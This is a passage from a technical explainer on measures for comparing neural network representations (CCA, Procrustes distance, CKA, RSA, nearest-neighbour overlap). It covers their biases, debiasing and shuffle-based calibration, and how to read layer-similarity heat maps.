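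With 500 prompts and 4,096 features, plain regression also gives a score of 1 for every pair, because the fit can reproduce any centered column exactly. Researchers who compare models with brains often penalize large weights and measure the fit on held-out data. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) did both in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, testing predictions on experimental conditions left out of the fit. With both changes, the score depends on the size of the penalty and on how the researcher splits the data.

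### Procrustes distance and shape metrics

Orthogonal Procrustes distance allows less freedom. It rotates or reflects one layer to bring it as close as possible to the other and measures the gap that remains:

$$d^2 = \min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert X - YQ \rVert_F^2 = \lVert X \rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y \rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_*$$

The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. To compute it, one centers both layers, divides each by its Frobenius norm, and sums the singular values of $Y^\top X$. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) lists Procrustes among the methods that need layers of equal width, but adding columns of zeros to the narrower layer makes the widths equal.

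After that normalization, Procrustes distance ignores the same changes as linear CKA, and both use the table $Y^\top X$. Procrustes adds up the singular values of this table, while CKA adds up their squares, which gives the large directions more influence. The sum of the singular values after normalization is the cosine of the Procrustes angle. It is 0.89 for the square and its stretched copy, and 0.5 for the second pair of layers, whose linear CKA is 0.91.

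Cloos and colleagues worked out what happens if noise of equal variance replaces one principal direction of a layer. With $\lambda_i$ for the variance along each direction, the similarity between the original layer and the altered one is approximately

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{\sum_{i \neq k} \lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} \qquad\qquad \text{Procrustes cosine} \approx \frac{\sum_{i \neq k} \lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

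Replacing one of the ten small directions in a layer from the second example lowers CKA only to 0.99 and the Procrustes cosine only to 0.95. Cloos and colleagues convert the angle for that cosine into a score from 0 to 1, which makes small differences easier to see. Here that score is 0.80.

Ding and colleagues found a similar gap in BERT's last layer. They deleted principal directions, starting with the smallest, until the distance from the original layer exceeded the distance between copies trained from different seeds. They also trained a linear classifier on the hidden states to tell positive from negative sentences. It was 80% accurate on the full layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

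| Measure | Directions deleted before the change stood out | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

A researcher who used only linear CKA would have missed the loss of most of the information about sentiment.

Procrustes distance also satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Clustering depends on this property, because two models that are both close to a third should not be far from each other. The angle between representations has this property, but one minus its cosine does not. If the angles between A and B and between B and C are both 30 degrees, and the angle between A and C is 60 degrees, one minus the cosine gives distances of 0.13, 0.13 and 0.5. The distance from A to C is then almost twice the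 sum of the other two.

Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, use this idea to build a family of true distances. Each one applies a fixed transformation to the layers, then finds the best alignment from an allowed set. The set must be a group, so that aligning A to B is the same problem as aligning B to A, and its members must preserve distances. Allowing only reorderings of the units gives the strictest version, and allowing all rotations and reflections gives Procrustes. Whitening the layers first and taking the angle gives a distance based on CCA, and partial whitening gives distances between that and Procrustes. The looser versions need more inputs before their values settle. The angle whose cosine is linear CKA is also a true distance.

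Violations of the triangle inequality occur in practice. Williams and colleagues sampled 100,000 pairs from 2,000 image networks with different architectures and compared their first layers by one minus the cosine. About 10% of the pairs were involved in a violation. Among 48 regions of the mouse brain, 17 of 1,128 pairs were involved in one, yet clustering the regions by the angle instead still gave a noticeably different tree. A true distance also let them represent each network as a point in about 20 dimensions, with 95% of the distances distorted by at most about 10%. These positions predicted the networks' test accuracy moderately well, even when they came from the first layer, which had the same design in every network.

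### Scores as agreement between readouts

The previous section described linear CKA as the average agreement between linear decoders fitted to two layers. Harvey and colleagues show that CCA is the same kind of average with a different penalty on the decoder. For a target z, with one number per input, they choose the decoder's weights w to maximize

$$\frac{1}{n} z^\top X w - \frac{1}{2} w^\top (aC + bI)\, w$$

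where C is the layer's covariance matrix. The first term is large when the decoder's outputs line up with the target. The number a sets the penalty on large outputs, and b sets the penalty on large weights. The best decoder's outputs are then $K_X z$, where

$$K_X = \frac{1}{n} X (aC + bI)^{-1} X^\top$$

If a decoder is fitted to each layer, the inner product of the two decoders' outputs, averaged over targets with uncorrelated values, is $\mathrm{tr}(K_X K_Y)$. Normalizing this gives linear CKA when a = 0 and b is positive, and the mean squared correlation of CCA when a = 1 and b = 0. When a = 1 and b is positive, the decoder is ordinary ridge regression, and the average squared difference between the two decoders' outputs is the squared GULP distance.

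This explains why the two scores treat low-variance directions so differently. Reading out such a direction requires large weights, which are penalized in the decoders behind CKA but not in those behind CCA. It also gives another way to understand the 2019 theorem. With 500 prompts and 4,096 features, a decoder with unpenalized weights can reproduce any centered target exactly from any layer, so all such decoders agree.

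An average can hide the targets on which two layers disagree most. Harvey and colleagues show that the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $\frac{1}{2}(K_X K_Y + K_Y K_X)$ give the best and worst agreement for any single target of fixed size, so a researcher can report these alongside the average.

Procrustes distance isn't an average of this kind, but it limits one. If P is the Procrustes distance, D² is the average squared difference between the decoders' outputs, and both layers have a total variance of 1, then

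$$\frac{P^4}{R} \le D^2 \le \frac{4P^2 - P^4}{R}$$

R is roughly the number of directions in which the two Gram matrices differ. A small Procrustes distance guarantees a small D², but the reverse is guaranteed only when R is small. P² and D² can each be as high as 2. In the second example, R is 20 and P² is 1, but D² is only 0.05, the lowest value the inequality allows. Cloos and colleagues found the same asymmetry by adjusting artificial data to reach chosen pairs of scores against a brain recording. A high Procrustes score required a high CKA, but a high CKA was compatible with a wide range of Procrustes scores.

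### Rank correlation between distance tables

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), the method from neuroscience that compares two tables of dissimilarities, can ignore changes that no linear map could undo. Its traditional score, as Williams and colleagues note, is Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces every dissimilarity with its position in the order from smallest to largest:

$$\mathrm{RSA} = \mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{rank}(d^X_{ij}),\ \mathrm{rank}(d^Y_{ij})\big) \quad \text{over all pairs } i < j$$

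This score depends only on the order of the dissimilarities. With ordinary distances, tripling the first unit of the square gives a rank correlation of 0.87 with the original. Multiplying that unit by 100 instead also gives 0.87, because the order is the same as after tripling, while linear CKA drops from 0.78 to 0.71. Using only the order is useful for comparing a brain scan with a model, because nobody knows how their distance scales correspond.

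The name RSA covers many different calculations. For the square and its tripled copy, an ordinary correlation between squared distances gives 0.59 instead of 0.87. Williams shows that RSA becomes equivalent to CKA if one adds a centering step, and centering the squared distances in this example does give 0.78. The score also depends on the choice of dissimilarity. Rotation leaves distances between points unchanged, but it generally changes one minus the correlation between two hidden states because correlation, like LayerNorm, subtracts the average of each vector's entries, which singles out one direction. A paper that reports an RSA score therefore needs to state which dissimilarity it uses and how it compares the dissimilarities, including any centering.

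### Nearest-neighbour overlap

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap keeps even less of the distance table. For each input, one lists the k closest other inputs in each layer, counts how many appear in both lists, divides by k and averages over the inputs:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_i |A_i \cap B_i|$$

Here $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the two lists for input $i$. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measure depends only on which inputs are neighbours, so their distances can differ between the layers without changing the score.

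Suppose two layers separate 1,000 prompts into two distant topics of 500 each, but arrange the prompts within each topic in unrelated ways. Linear CKA will be close to 1 because the distance between the topics dominates. With k = 10, the expected neighbour overlap is 10/499, or about 0.02. Conversely, if a layer consists of many tight groups of prompts, moving whole groups around can greatly lower CKA while the overlap stays at 1.

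A variant called centered kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA) combines the two approaches. It calculates CKA but includes a pair of inputs only if the second is among the k nearest neighbours of the first in both layers:

$$\mathrm{Align}(K, L) = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, \bar{K}_{ij} \bar{L}_{ij}, \qquad \mathrm{CKNNA} = \frac{\mathrm{Align}(K, L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Align}(K, K)\,\mathrm{Align}(L, L)}}$$

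Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is 1 for the pairs that are included and 0 for the rest, and the bars denote centering. CKNNA depends on the size of the inner products between neighbours, which plain overlap ignores. When k is large enough to include all the inputs, CKNNA becomes CKA.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) introduced CKNNA in a study of whether language models and image models become more alike as they improve. On 1,024 matched pictures and texts, better language models agreed more with image models. This trend was weaker under ordinary CKA, which is CKNNA with k = 1,024, and became more pronounced as k fell.

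The result also depends on the number of inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) tested collections of up to about a million inputs and found that the trend in neighbour overlap weakens as the collection grows. The ten nearest neighbours among a million texts are much more alike than the ten nearest among 1,024, so the test becomes stricter. Raising k makes it more lenient, and the overlap reaches 1 when k includes every other input. The choice of k may matter less for ranking models than for the score. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025), CKNNA rose steadily with k on one dataset, but the order of the model pairs hardly changed.

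### Comparing several layers at once

All these measures compare one layer with one other. Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, extend CKA to whole networks using diffusion geometry, which describes a dataset through random walks between its points. They turn a centered Gram matrix $\bar{K}$ into a table of probabilities for stepping from one input to another:

$$P = \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top + c\bar{K}$$

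The number c is the largest that leaves no entry negative. Centering P recovers $\bar{K}$ up to scale, so CKA computed from these tables is unchanged. But tables of probabilities can be multiplied. Khandait and Gerken multiply the tables from several layers of one network and compare the product with another network's product. This removes the need to decide which layer to match with which.

They also raise a single layer's table to a power t, which corresponds to a walk of t steps. For linear CKA, the two parts of P multiply to zero, so this raises each eigenvalue of the Gram matrix to the power t. The large directions then dominate even more. With t = 2, the second pair of layers would score 0.999 instead of 0.91.

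### Choosing between the measures

| Measure | What it ignores | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | Every invertible linear map | Asking whether two layers hold the same linearly readable information, with many more inputs than features |
| SVCCA | Invertible linear maps among the directions it keeps, and all smaller directions | The same question when small directions are mostly noise; report the threshold |
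| PWCCA | Invertible linear maps, but only when the layers match perfectly | The same question when small directions should count for less |
| Linear regression | Invertible linear maps of the predicting layer; rotation and uniform scaling of the other | Asking whether one layer contains what another contains, tested on held-out inputs |
| Procrustes distance, normalized | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling, shifts | Detecting changes in smaller directions; clustering models |
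| Linear CKA | The same as Procrustes, and in practice most changes in small directions | Comparing the overall arrangement of inputs, including across widths |
| RSA with rank correlation | Any change that keeps the order of the dissimilarities | Comparing systems with different scales, such as brains and models |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Any change that keeps each input's nearest neighbours | Checking whether the closest inputs stay the same |
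| CKNNA | Relations between inputs that are not neighbours in both layers | Checking local structure while still counting how similar neighbours are |
| CKA on multiplied layer tables | Which layer of one network matches which layer of another | Comparing whole networks |

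## Why a high score can mean little

None of the measures in the previous section has a fixed scale for interpreting its scores. With few inputs, linear CKA can be 0.9 for two layers that have nothing in common. It can also be near 0 when a group of inputs has shifted, even if both layers serve a classifier equally well. Most of these problems have remedies, but the remedies have drawbacks.

### Few inputs, many features

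Random numbers show the first problem most clearly. Suppose X and Y are activation matrices with n rows and p columns, whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 1. After centering, the numerator of linear CKA is the sum of the squared entries of $Y^\top X$. Each of these p² entries is a sum of products of unrelated numbers, so it averages zero, but its square averages n − 1. The numerator therefore averages p²(n − 1).

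The denominator is about the sum of the squared entries of $X^\top X$. The p(p − 1) entries off the diagonal again have squares that average n − 1. The p entries on the diagonal compare a feature with itself, and their squares average (n − 1)(n + 1). The total is p(n − 1)(n + p), which gives

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{p^2(n-1)}{p(n-1)(n+p)} = \frac{p}{n+p}$$

Two unrelated layers with p features each score about p/(n + p) when compared on n inputs, so with 100 inputs and 1,000 features they score about 0.91. If the layers have different widths, the score expected by chance is the square root of the product of their two values of p/(n + p).

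Two unrelated sets of random vectors can get a high similarity score because their Gram matrices look alike. In a space with 1,000 dimensions, random vectors have nearly equal lengths and are nearly at right angles to each other. Each Gram matrix therefore has large, nearly equal numbers on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and small numbers everywhere else.

The same effect inflates real similarity. Suppose each feature in one layer has a partner in the other, and all the partners correlate equally strongly. If the score with unlimited inputs would be s, the score with n inputs is about (p + ns)/(p + n). For layers with 4,096 features, this gives:

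| Inputs | Score if the layers are unrelated | Score if the true value is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 500 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 5,000 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 50,000 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves that, in this setting and with a fixed number of inputs, the score approaches 1 as the layers get wider, however weak the true similarity is. A study that compares small models with large ones can therefore find growing similarity when only the width has grown.

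These figures are a worst case, because they assume that a layer varies equally in every direction. The participation ratio measures how many directions a layer effectively uses. With $\lambda_i$ for the variance along each principal direction, it is

$$D = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The participation ratio D equals the number of units p if all the variances are equal, and 1 if one direction has all the variance. For normally distributed hidden states, the chance level is given by the same formula with D in place of p. With 500 inputs, a layer with 4,096 units but a participation ratio of 50 has a chance level of 0.09, not the 0.89 that using p would give. The inflation thus depends on the layer as well as on the number of inputs, and cannot be determined from the model's width alone.

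### What debiasing does

The usual remedy is to leave out the diagonal of the Gram matrices. Song and colleagues published an unbiased estimator of HSIC in 2007 that does this, and Kornblith and colleagues put it into CKA in a later version of their paper. One sets the diagonal of each Gram matrix to zero and then centers the other entries with slightly different divisors than usual:

$$\tilde K_{ij} = K_{ij} - \frac{r_i + r_j}{n-2} + \frac{t}{(n-1)(n-2)} \qquad (i \neq j)$$

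Here $r_i$ is the sum of row i, and t is the sum of all the entries. The diagonal stays at zero. Debiased CKA is the cosine between the two resulting tables. It ranges from −1 to 1 and averages about 0 for unrelated layers, so small negative scores are normal.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) shows how much the correction can matter. The paper first compares a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with others that have between 10 and 250,000 columns. By the formula above, ordinary CKA should rise from 0.07 to 0.71 over that range. It did rise steeply, while debiased CKA stayed near zero.

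They then compared two image networks with the brain activity of three people who had looked at 720 pictures in a scanner. Ordinary CKA was high even when random numbers replaced the brain data, and only slightly higher for matched pictures than for shuffled ones. For magnetic recordings of brain activity, matching made no difference. Debiased CKA was zero for random and shuffled data and slightly positive for the matched scans. Only the debiased scores reproduced an earlier finding that the first visual areas of the brain resemble the first layers of a network, and later areas the later layers. Inflation had hidden this pattern in the ordinary scores.

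Studies of language models have the same problem. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) examines methods for checking whether one model derives from another. These methods often use few prompts and wide layers. Ordinary CKA gave high similarity scores to unrelated random representations, and debiasing removed most of that similarity. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) uses debiased CKA as its main measure for this reason, with nearest-neighbour overlap as a check.

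Debiased CKA estimates the score that many more inputs of the same kind would give. For the square and its stretched copy from the earlier sections, it is 0.59, while ordinary linear CKA is 0.78. If those four inputs are the only ones of interest, no estimate is needed, and 0.78 is the cosine between the two Gram matrices.

Debiasing can also cause an error in the opposite direction when a researcher has only some of a layer's units. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that debiased CKA is then too low. If all units have the same variance, the average score is approximately

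$$\frac{\text{true CKA}}{\sqrt{\left(1 + \frac{D_X - 1}{q_X}\right)\left(1 + \frac{D_Y - 1}{q_Y}\right)}}$$

where $q_X$ and $q_Y$ are the numbers of units sampled. With 200 units from each of two populations that match perfectly and have a participation ratio of 300, debiased CKA comes out at about 0.40 instead of 1. This matters mainly for brain recordings, and for anyone who saves memory by keeping a random subset of units. Chun and colleagues offer an estimator that corrects for both kinds of sampling. A comparison of two complete layers does not need it.

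### Inputs and directions that dominate the score

Debiasing doesn't change the fact that linear CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variance. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what follows when part of a layer shifts. Take a centered layer, make a copy, and move some of the inputs in the copy a distance c in one direction. As c grows, linear CKA between the layer and its copy approaches

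$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \cdot \frac{\lVert \text{mean of the inputs left in place} \rVert^2}{\text{mean squared length of all inputs}} \cdot \sqrt{D}$$

where ρ is the share of inputs left in place. When c is very large, the copy's Gram matrix records little except which inputs moved, and the score measures how prominent that division was in the original layer. The next layer may ignore the shift completely, since it only needs weights at right angles to the direction of movement.

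A single outlier can bring the similarity score close to zero. After centering, moving one input away from all the others is the same as moving all the others away from it, so ρ is 1/n. With 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 100 and an outlier that started at a typical distance from the centre, the score approaches about 0.001 as the outlier moves farther away, even though the two layers are identical on the other 9,999 inputs.

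Davari and colleagues tested this on the small image network from the 2019 layer-matching check. They took the last hidden layer's responses to 10,000 pictures and shifted the responses to one class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and shifted versions fell to nearly 0, yet one linear classifier still sorted more than 90% of the pictures correctly in both. Shifting the response to a single picture had a similar effect, but it had to move much further. In a test with artificial data, CKA with an RBF kernel was just as sensitive at most bandwidths. It was unaffected at a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance, but that setting had been worse at matching layers in 2019.

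Next they retrained the network to change its CKA scores while keeping its outputs the same. The original was 85.9% accurate. A version whose layers all resembled each other reached 85.5%, and a version whose layers were as different as possible reached 85.4%. Another version, whose table of scores between layers looked like a Christmas tree, reached 85.5%. In the version with similar layers, training had moved a cluster of same-class pictures away from the rest, as the theorem would suggest, although the training goal did not specify how to change the scores.

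Davari and colleagues note that many applications may never encounter such shifts, and they do not conclude that CKA is useless. Their experiments show that the score can fail to reflect how similarly networks function, but not that it usually does. The warning matters most for downloaded models whose training details only the developer knows.

Outliers can also raise the score. If the same input lies far enough from the rest in both layers, ordinary linear CKA is close to 1 however the other inputs are arranged. Debiasing removes the effect of one shared outlier because it excludes the diagonal of each layer's Gram matrix, which contains the outlier's very large entry. Two outliers that lie close together in both layers still raise the debiased score, because they also produce large entries off the diagonal.

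In language models, the more common problem is a few units with very large values. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. In models like this, one or two principal directions account for 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers. In Llama-3-8B, the largest values are only 30 to 40, and reaching the same share takes hundreds of directions. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports less concentration on average. The largest unit had about 9% of the variance, ranging from 1% to 17% across models, and the top five had about 19%.

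A shared direction can dominate linear CKA even if it holds little of the variance. If two layers share one direction that holds 9% of each layer's variance, and the rest is spread evenly across 1,000 directions that have no counterpart in the other layer, the score is 0.91 even with unlimited inputs.

One remedy is to clip the largest values. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* does this for a different statistic, limiting the five units with the most variance to within three standard deviations of their mean. Because clipping acts on individual units, rotating the hidden states beforehand can change the resulting CKA score. Clipping may also discard information the model uses. It seems safer to report the score both with and without clipping, alongside a measure such as Procrustes distance that gives more weight to low-variance directions.

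Some high scores have causes other than outliers. Davari and colleagues compared a trained image network with one trained on random labels and an untrained one. The early layers of the trained network scored high against those of both other networks, although their filters looked very different and their features were not equally useful for classification. This is probably because early layers keep much of the arrangement already present in the images, regardless of training. An untrained network of the same design is therefore a useful baseline.

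### Finding the chance level by shuffling

For most measures, nobody has derived a correction like the one for CKA. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* describes a procedure that works for any of them, because it finds the chance level from the data at hand:

1. Compute the score for the correctly paired activation matrices.
2. Shuffle the rows of one matrix, so that each input meets a random partner, and compute the score again. Both matrices keep their own shape, and only the pairing changes.
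3. Repeat the shuffle at least 200 times.
4. Sort all the scores, including the real one, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201.
5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one, add one, and divide by 201. This is the p-value.
6. Rescale the real score s so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

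$$s_{\text{calibrated}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau}\right)$$

The square and its stretched copy have only four inputs, which can be ordered in 24 ways. Eight of these orders give a linear CKA of 0.78, eight give 0.70 and eight give 0.08. A third of the orders score as high as the correct one, so 0.78 is no evidence that the two layers are related.

With more inputs, the rescaling can bring the score close to the true value. For 100 inputs and 1,000 features, a true similarity of 0.25 gives an ordinary score of about 0.93, but a calibrated score of about 0.24 with a threshold of 0.91. In simulations with 1,024 inputs, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA.

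The shuffling procedure is fast for CKA because each shuffle reorders the Gram matrices without recomputing them. On an older graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers. CCA and Procrustes distance require more computation because each shuffle needs a new matrix decomposition.

Chance levels differ widely between measures. The chance level of Procrustes similarity rises with width, much as it does for CKA. For the average correlation in CCA, it peaks when there are about as many features as inputs, and for rank-based RSA it stays near zero. For nearest-neighbour overlap with k neighbours and n inputs, it is k/(n − 1) at any width, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

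Searching for the best match between layers also inflates scores. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores will be well above the average. Deeper models have more pairs, so they look more similar. To correct for this, one has to apply the same shuffle to every layer of one model, find the highest score across all pairs, repeat this with new shuffles, and compare the real maximum with the shuffled ones. Correcting each pair separately doesn't account for choosing the highest score.

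A shuffle test assumes that any row could trade places with any other if the layers were unrelated. If a dataset has 200 sentences with five paraphrases each, its 1,000 rows are not independent, and a free shuffle would break up the groups and give the wrong chance level. One should then shuffle within groups or move whole groups, depending on the question. Passing the test also shows only that the layers have some relationship. A trained and an untrained network could pass easily if both preserve some of the arrangement of their inputs.

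### What calibration does to a claim about convergence

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* applies the procedure to the claim that models of different kinds represent the world more similarly as they improve. It repeats the previous section's comparison of language and image models with 204 pairs of models. The widths ranged from about a fifth to eight times the number of inputs, so the chance level varied greatly between pairs. For each measure, one can calculate how strongly the score correlates with the language model's ability.

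| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Debiased CKA still showed a trend before calibration, which suggests that both the width and the search for the best pair of layers contributed to the trend. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* concludes that evidence for convergence in the overall arrangement largely disappears after calibration. The result for debiased CKA supports this conclusion, but it may be slightly too strong for linear CKA and Procrustes, whose remaining correlations of about 0.4 are not negligible.

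Agreement on which inputs are neighbours remained after calibration. All 204 pairs also beat chance under both kinds of measure, so the dispute is about the trend, not whether any similarity exists. RBF CKA with a small bandwidth, which depends on the distances between nearby inputs, showed no agreement after calibration. The models seem to share neighbours but not the distances between them. The paper calls this narrower claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

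Even that claim may depend on the size of the collection. *Back into Plato's Cave* reports that, as the collection grows, overlap in the single nearest neighbour falls by a factor of 50 between language and image models, but by at most a factor of two between two models of the same kind. The stricter test that a larger collection imposes may therefore not be the only reason for the drop. The agreement in small collections may be real but coarse, meaning only that both models put pictures of dogs near other dogs. Shuffling could not reveal this, because coarse agreement is also far above chance.

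### Sampling error and noisy training data

A score corrected for chance still varies with the particular inputs. Xiong and colleagues give a limit on this error for centered kernel distance, the unnormalized relative of CKA. If d is the true distance, the variance of their estimate of d² is at most

$$C\left(d^2 \varepsilon + \varepsilon^2\right), \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{p_X} + \frac{1}{p_Y}$$

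for n inputs and $p_X$ and $p_Y$ sampled units. The constant C depends on how extreme the units' activity can be. The rate at which the error shrinks does not depend on how many dimensions the inputs vary in, so natural images or sentences do not require vastly more samples than simple stimuli. The first term also shrinks as the layers become more alike, which makes small distances easier to estimate.

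Because ε adds the three fractions, the error depends mostly on the smallest sample. With 100 inputs and 100 units from each system, ε is 0.03. Raising the number of inputs to 10,000 lowers it only to 0.0201, whereas doubling all three samples lowers it to 0.015. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend using about as many inputs as units. They found the predicted pattern in random networks, trained image networks and recordings from monkeys.

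The advice is most useful for brain recordings. In an artificial network, a researcher can record every unit, and if the question concerns two particular layers, only the inputs are a sample, so adding inputs keeps reducing the error. To estimate the error, Xiong and colleagues suggest the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing data with replacement and measures how much the result varies. The bootstrap becomes unreliable when the true distance is near zero, where a permutation test works better. Xiong and colleagues have no comparable bound for CKA itself.

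Larger test sets cannot remove noise that entered during training. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of networks on separate noisy samples of the same task. They measured how well an input's nearest neighbour in one network predicts its neighbours in the other. For a simple linear network, they derived the correlation r between what the two networks learn. It depends on the signal-to-noise ratio S and on a, the number of training examples per input feature:

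$$r = \frac{S}{S + \frac{1}{a-1}} \ \text{ if } a > 1, \qquad r = \frac{aS}{S + \frac{1}{1-a}} \ \text{ if } a < 1$$

With a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, the correlation between the two networks is 0.36 at half an example per feature, falls to 0 at one example, and rises to 0.83 at two. At one example per feature, each network has just enough freedom to fit its training data exactly, including the noise. The noise differs between the networks, so what they learn is almost uncorrelated.

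Networks with a nonlinear layer showed the same dip, though it did not reach zero. Image classifiers trained on separate sets of pictures also showed it, and noisier labels made them less alike. When there were more training examples than parameters, networks trained at different noise levels could perform equally well but differ in how closely they matched each other. Umar and Laio used a neighbour-based measure, so their numbers do not apply to CKA. But one pair of models may score lower than another because of the amount or quality of their training data rather than their design.

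### What to report with a score

Armenta gives an example of clear reporting. The comparison used 25,000 inputs and layers of 1,024 or 2,048 features, with debiased CKA, and shuffled pairs scored at most 0.00054. A reader can see at once that chance does not explain the results. A report of a similarity score should include:

- the number of inputs, the number of features in each layer, and whether the estimator is ordinary or debiased
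- the scores of shuffled pairs, the number of shuffles, and how the shuffle treated related inputs
- how many pairs of layers the researcher searched, with the same search applied to the shuffled data
- the share of variance in the largest few directions, and the score with and without any outliers
- an interval that shows how much the score varies across samples of inputs
- the score of an untrained network of the same design, if the claim is about learning
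- the result from at least one measure that weights directions or distances differently

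## What comparisons of layers and models have shown

Researchers usually present comparisons of many layers as heat maps, which are colour-coded tables of similarity scores. The best-known findings from heat maps date from 2019 to 2022 and concern small image classifiers. More recent studies compare language models with one another, and a few put one model's hidden states into another to test whether the second model can use them.

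### How to read a heat map

A heat map of one network lists its layers along both axes, from input to output. The colour of each cell shows the similarity, usually measured with linear CKA, between the layer in that row and the layer in that column. This invented example uses numbers instead of colours.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
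| Layer 2 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Layer 3 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Layer 4 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Layer 5 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Each cell on the diagonal is 1 because it compares a layer with itself, and the two halves mirror each other because CKA gives the same score in either order. The cells next to the diagonal show how much the hidden states change from one layer to the next. Here the hidden states change a lot up to layer 3 and hardly at all afterwards, so layers 3 to 5 would appear as a bright square.

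When a heat map compares two networks, the rows represent the layers of one and the columns represent the layers of the other. Values on the diagonal can then fall below 1, and the map may not be symmetric. Two networks of the same design that learned similar things produce a bright line along the diagonal. Kornblith and colleagues also compared networks of different depths and found that the extra layers of a deeper network effectively fit between the layers of a shallower one.

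A bright square in a heat map of layer similarity has several possible causes. The layers may be doing very little, or each may add only a small update to a large running sum. A single direction or a handful of inputs may also dominate the score in all the layers. These cases can look the same on the heat map, so telling them apart takes a second test.

### Excess depth and residual networks in 2019

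Kornblith and colleagues ran such a test on a small convolutional network whose layers they repeated two, four or eight times. Doubling the depth improved accuracy, but repeating the layers more often reduced it. In the deepest network, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. They then trained a simple classifier on each layer's hidden states. The classifiers' accuracy kept rising with depth in the shallower networks, but stopped improving less than halfway through the deepest one. These classifier results are convincing evidence that the bright region in this case marked layers that contributed nothing.

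They found no such problem in residual networks (ResNets), in which each block of layers adds its result to a running sum, as in transformers. The heat map of a 62-layer ResNet had a grid pattern that came from the network's design. Hidden states taken just after an addition resembled other post-addition states, while those from inside the blocks did not. A transformer heat map that includes both kinds of hidden states could show a similar pattern, which would reveal little about what the layers had learned.

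Kornblith and colleagues also compared networks trained on a ten-class image set with networks trained on a hundred-class set. Only the early layers were similar. Untrained networks scored much lower, but not in the later experiment by Davari and colleagues, so the untrained baseline seems to depend on the setup.

As width increased, networks became more similar to each other, with scores rising soonest in the early layers and approaching 1. Ordinary CKA gives inflated scores in wide layers, which may explain some of this increase, although the 10,000 test images would have limited the inflation.

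### The block structure and the pictures behind it

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, trained ResNets of many widths and depths. The heat maps of small networks showed the grid pattern. As the networks got wider or deeper, a large bright square, which they named the block structure, appeared, mostly in the later layers. It was present in every training run, but its size and position varied. Narrower networks also developed it when trained on fewer pictures, so its appearance depended on how large the network was relative to its training data.

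In the layers inside the square, the first principal direction accounted for most of the variance and stayed nearly the same from layer to layer. When one direction accounts for almost all of the variance in each of two layers, their linear CKA is close to the squared cosine between their first directions. Removing the first direction nearly eliminated the square. Removing some of the layers in the square had little effect on the network's accuracy.

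The block structure was unique to each network. Even when only the random seed differed, layers inside it had no reasonable counterparts in other networks, unlike layers outside it. It was unclear how a direction could be so important in one network and absent from another that differed only in its seed.

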